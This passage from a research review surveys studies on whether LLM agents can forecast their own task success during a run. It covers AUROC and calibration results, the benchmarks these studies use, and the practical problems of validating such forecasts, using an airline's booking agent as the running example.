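The same effect may explain much of Llama's AUROC of 0.293. Its signed gap of +0.832 means that its average forecast was at least 0.83 in the last ten steps, compared with about 0.6 in the first ten. When forecasts rise during a run, the highest ones come in the late steps of failing episodes. This can push the pooled AUROC below 0.5 even if the model ranks the runs correctly at each step. Lin and colleagues conclude that a monitor would do better to ignore this signal than to trust it. That follows if the monitor uses one threshold for all steps, but the signal might still be useful for comparing runs at the same step.

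The experiments covered three open-weight models and one frontier model, which was run only on the short question-answering test. For Llama, 3 of 16 rounds of episodes were lost because of a time limit on the simulator's planner. The experiments did not test SAUP, UProp or the trained predictor from *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, so they don't show whether these methods beat a step count.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

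A forecast can rank runs well because it tracks how hard the task is, how well the current attempt is going, or only how far along the run is. An airline needs a forecast that tracks task difficulty if it wants to send difficult bookings to a clerk at the start, and one that tracks the current attempt if it wants to interrupt a failing run.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) separated these abilities. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld with several attempts at each task and a reward based on the Brier score of its forecasts. The table gives AUROCs for the untrained agent and for four versions of the training. All rows except the last cover the first three steps, where counting steps scores 0.50.

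| Comparison | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Any successful run with any failed run | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Easy tasks with hard tasks | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Any successful run with any failed run, first step only | 0.562 | 0.642–0.700 |

Training mainly helped the agent recognise hard tasks sooner. Before training, when set to give its most probable outputs, it stated 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks in one check. Training did not measurably improve its ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which was the test Hathidara had chosen in advance. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, the trained agent improved on this test over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over whole runs.

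Calibration seemed to improve far more, but Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement was the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Over all steps, the ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful runs, so a constant forecast of 5.7% would also have a Brier score of 0.054. In the first three steps, where 20% of the forecasts belonged to successful runs, the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, compared with 0.161 for a constant forecast, so they had learned only a little about individual runs.

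### Confidence halfway through a run

The longest runs in this literature are on web research tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models up to 80 tool calls to answer hard questions by searching and reading pages. The largest model had a trillion parameters, and all five stated their confidence at every step.

At the end of a run, stated confidence predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any token-probability measure exceeded 0.60, and at 90% all were still below 0.70. Combining five signals in a trained classifier did not help. The models were overconfident throughout. At the halfway point their average confidence was 77%, but their success rate was 31%, and the ECE was 0.46. At the end the ECE was still 0.34.

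A warning rule that flagged every run with confidence below 0.9 at the halfway point caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, hardly more than the 62% failure rate across all runs. Applied at the end, the same rule caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, agents changed search direction at least once in 87% of runs. Low confidence in an abandoned idea is a poor guide to the final answer. Confidence became more predictive after the last change of direction, as this explanation implies, but those steps are also closer to the end of the run, where confidence is more predictive anyway.

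Early confidence was more useful for command-line work. On TerminalBench, three models had halfway AUROCs of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.78. Commands change files, so early decisions constrain later ones, and the agents changed direction less often. A rebooking may fall between the two kinds of task, since payments have lasting effects but fare searches don't.

The study measured progress as a fraction of the final length, which is unknown while the agent is still running, and its main comparison had no step-count baseline. A further experiment avoids the first problem by comparing the results of two policies. One paused the agent to reconsider whenever its confidence dropped. The other let it finish and restarted the task if the final confidence was low. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers with both models tested. Restarting does no harm when the agent is only doing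 research, but an airline's agent may already have bought a ticket, which a restart wouldn't undo.

### What current benchmarks score

Agent benchmarks usually report only how often the agent succeeds. Lin and colleagues list eight early exceptions, but none provides trajectories from several domains on which forecasts can be compared under the same rules. URAG measures how retrieved documents change a model's uncertainty, but its runs are short. MIRAGE-Bench traces hallucinations to parts of a system but does not test whether a confidence score would have predicted them. CAR-bench tests whether tool-using agents recognise their limits, and the robot benchmark by Yeke and colleagues tests whether agents abstain. Both score decisions, so neither shows whether an agent that states 70% confidence is right about 70% of the time.

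*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest report on reliability. The Princeton researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task from GAIA and τ-bench. They measured consistency between runs, robustness to faults and rewording, the severity of rule violations, and how well confidence predicted success. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. They were also generally better at giving successes higher confidence than failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

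Part of the improvement in calibration could reflect more accurate agents, because an overconfident agent's ECE and Brier score both fall as its success rate rises. Both measures depend on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which the ranking of models by calibration could reverse when accuracy was held fixed.

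The Princeton report collects a confidence estimate only once, after the run. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) also gives each run a single score, for agents such as GPT-5.5 working on software repair and other tool-heavy tasks.

| Work | When it scores confidence | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | After the run | Forecasts during the run; only one agent design per benchmark |
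| *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* | Once per run | Forecasts during the run |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | After the agent's last action | Forecasts during the run; large task sets |
| Li and colleagues | Every step | A step-count baseline in the main comparison; models without public weights |
| Hathidara | Every step | Models above 14 billion parameters |
| Lin and colleagues | Every step | Frontier models on long tasks; propagation methods and trained predictors |

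### Why validated methods are scarce

Long trajectories take a lot of computation to produce. The study by Li and colleagues required about 26,000 runs and, at the average lengths they report, over half a million steps. Calibrating one agent on one task takes much less. On HotpotQA, 25 runs with known outcomes were enough to improve on the calibration of the stated forecasts in about three quarters of resamples, and 200 were enough in almost all of them. More runs did not improve the ranking, because neither recalibration nor counting steps adds information about individual runs.

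Labels for single steps are scarcer still. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found that only four had labels for every turn. Labelling steps is slow because runs can exceed a hundred steps, and a person may need a couple of hours just to understand a task's rules. The checkpoint calibration error can be computed from final outcomes alone, but step labels are necessary for finding where a run went wrong or checking the confidence of single steps.

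The late steps, which matter most, have the least data. Only 15 of the 300 HotpotQA runs reached step 6, so the success rate there has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Getting 100 runs to that step would take about 2,000 runs. Lin and colleagues excluded steps with fewer than 30 runs from their worst-step error, which removed the two steps with the largest signed gaps.

Outcome labels can also be wrong. If an agent forecasts 80% and succeeds 80% of the time, but the grader wrongly fails one run in ten, the agent looks overconfident by 10 points. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, which markedly improved measured calibration. However, an agent that completes 80% of 26 tasks fails only about five, too few to test how well it ranks failures.

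Simulated customers make tests repeatable but unrealistically predictable. Bouchard and Chauhan set theirs to give the most probable replies to reduce random variation. A real customer may answer the same question differently on another day, so confidence estimates tested only on the simulator may be too high for real customers.

Models also change faster than researchers can test them. Newer models have already replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model Lin and colleagues tested in August 2026. A predictor fitted to one agent may be miscalibrated for the next. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* finds that such errors depend on the agent and persist even within a single benchmark. An airline that updates its model therefore needs to retest its forecasts.

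Finally, acting on a forecast changes the data needed to check it. If an airline hands every run with a forecast below 0.5 to a clerk, its records no longer show how often the agent would have succeeded on those runs. The airline could let a random tenth of these runs continue and count each one ten times in the calibration test. If a failure would mean a wrong payment, the airline would have to let them continue in a simulator instead.
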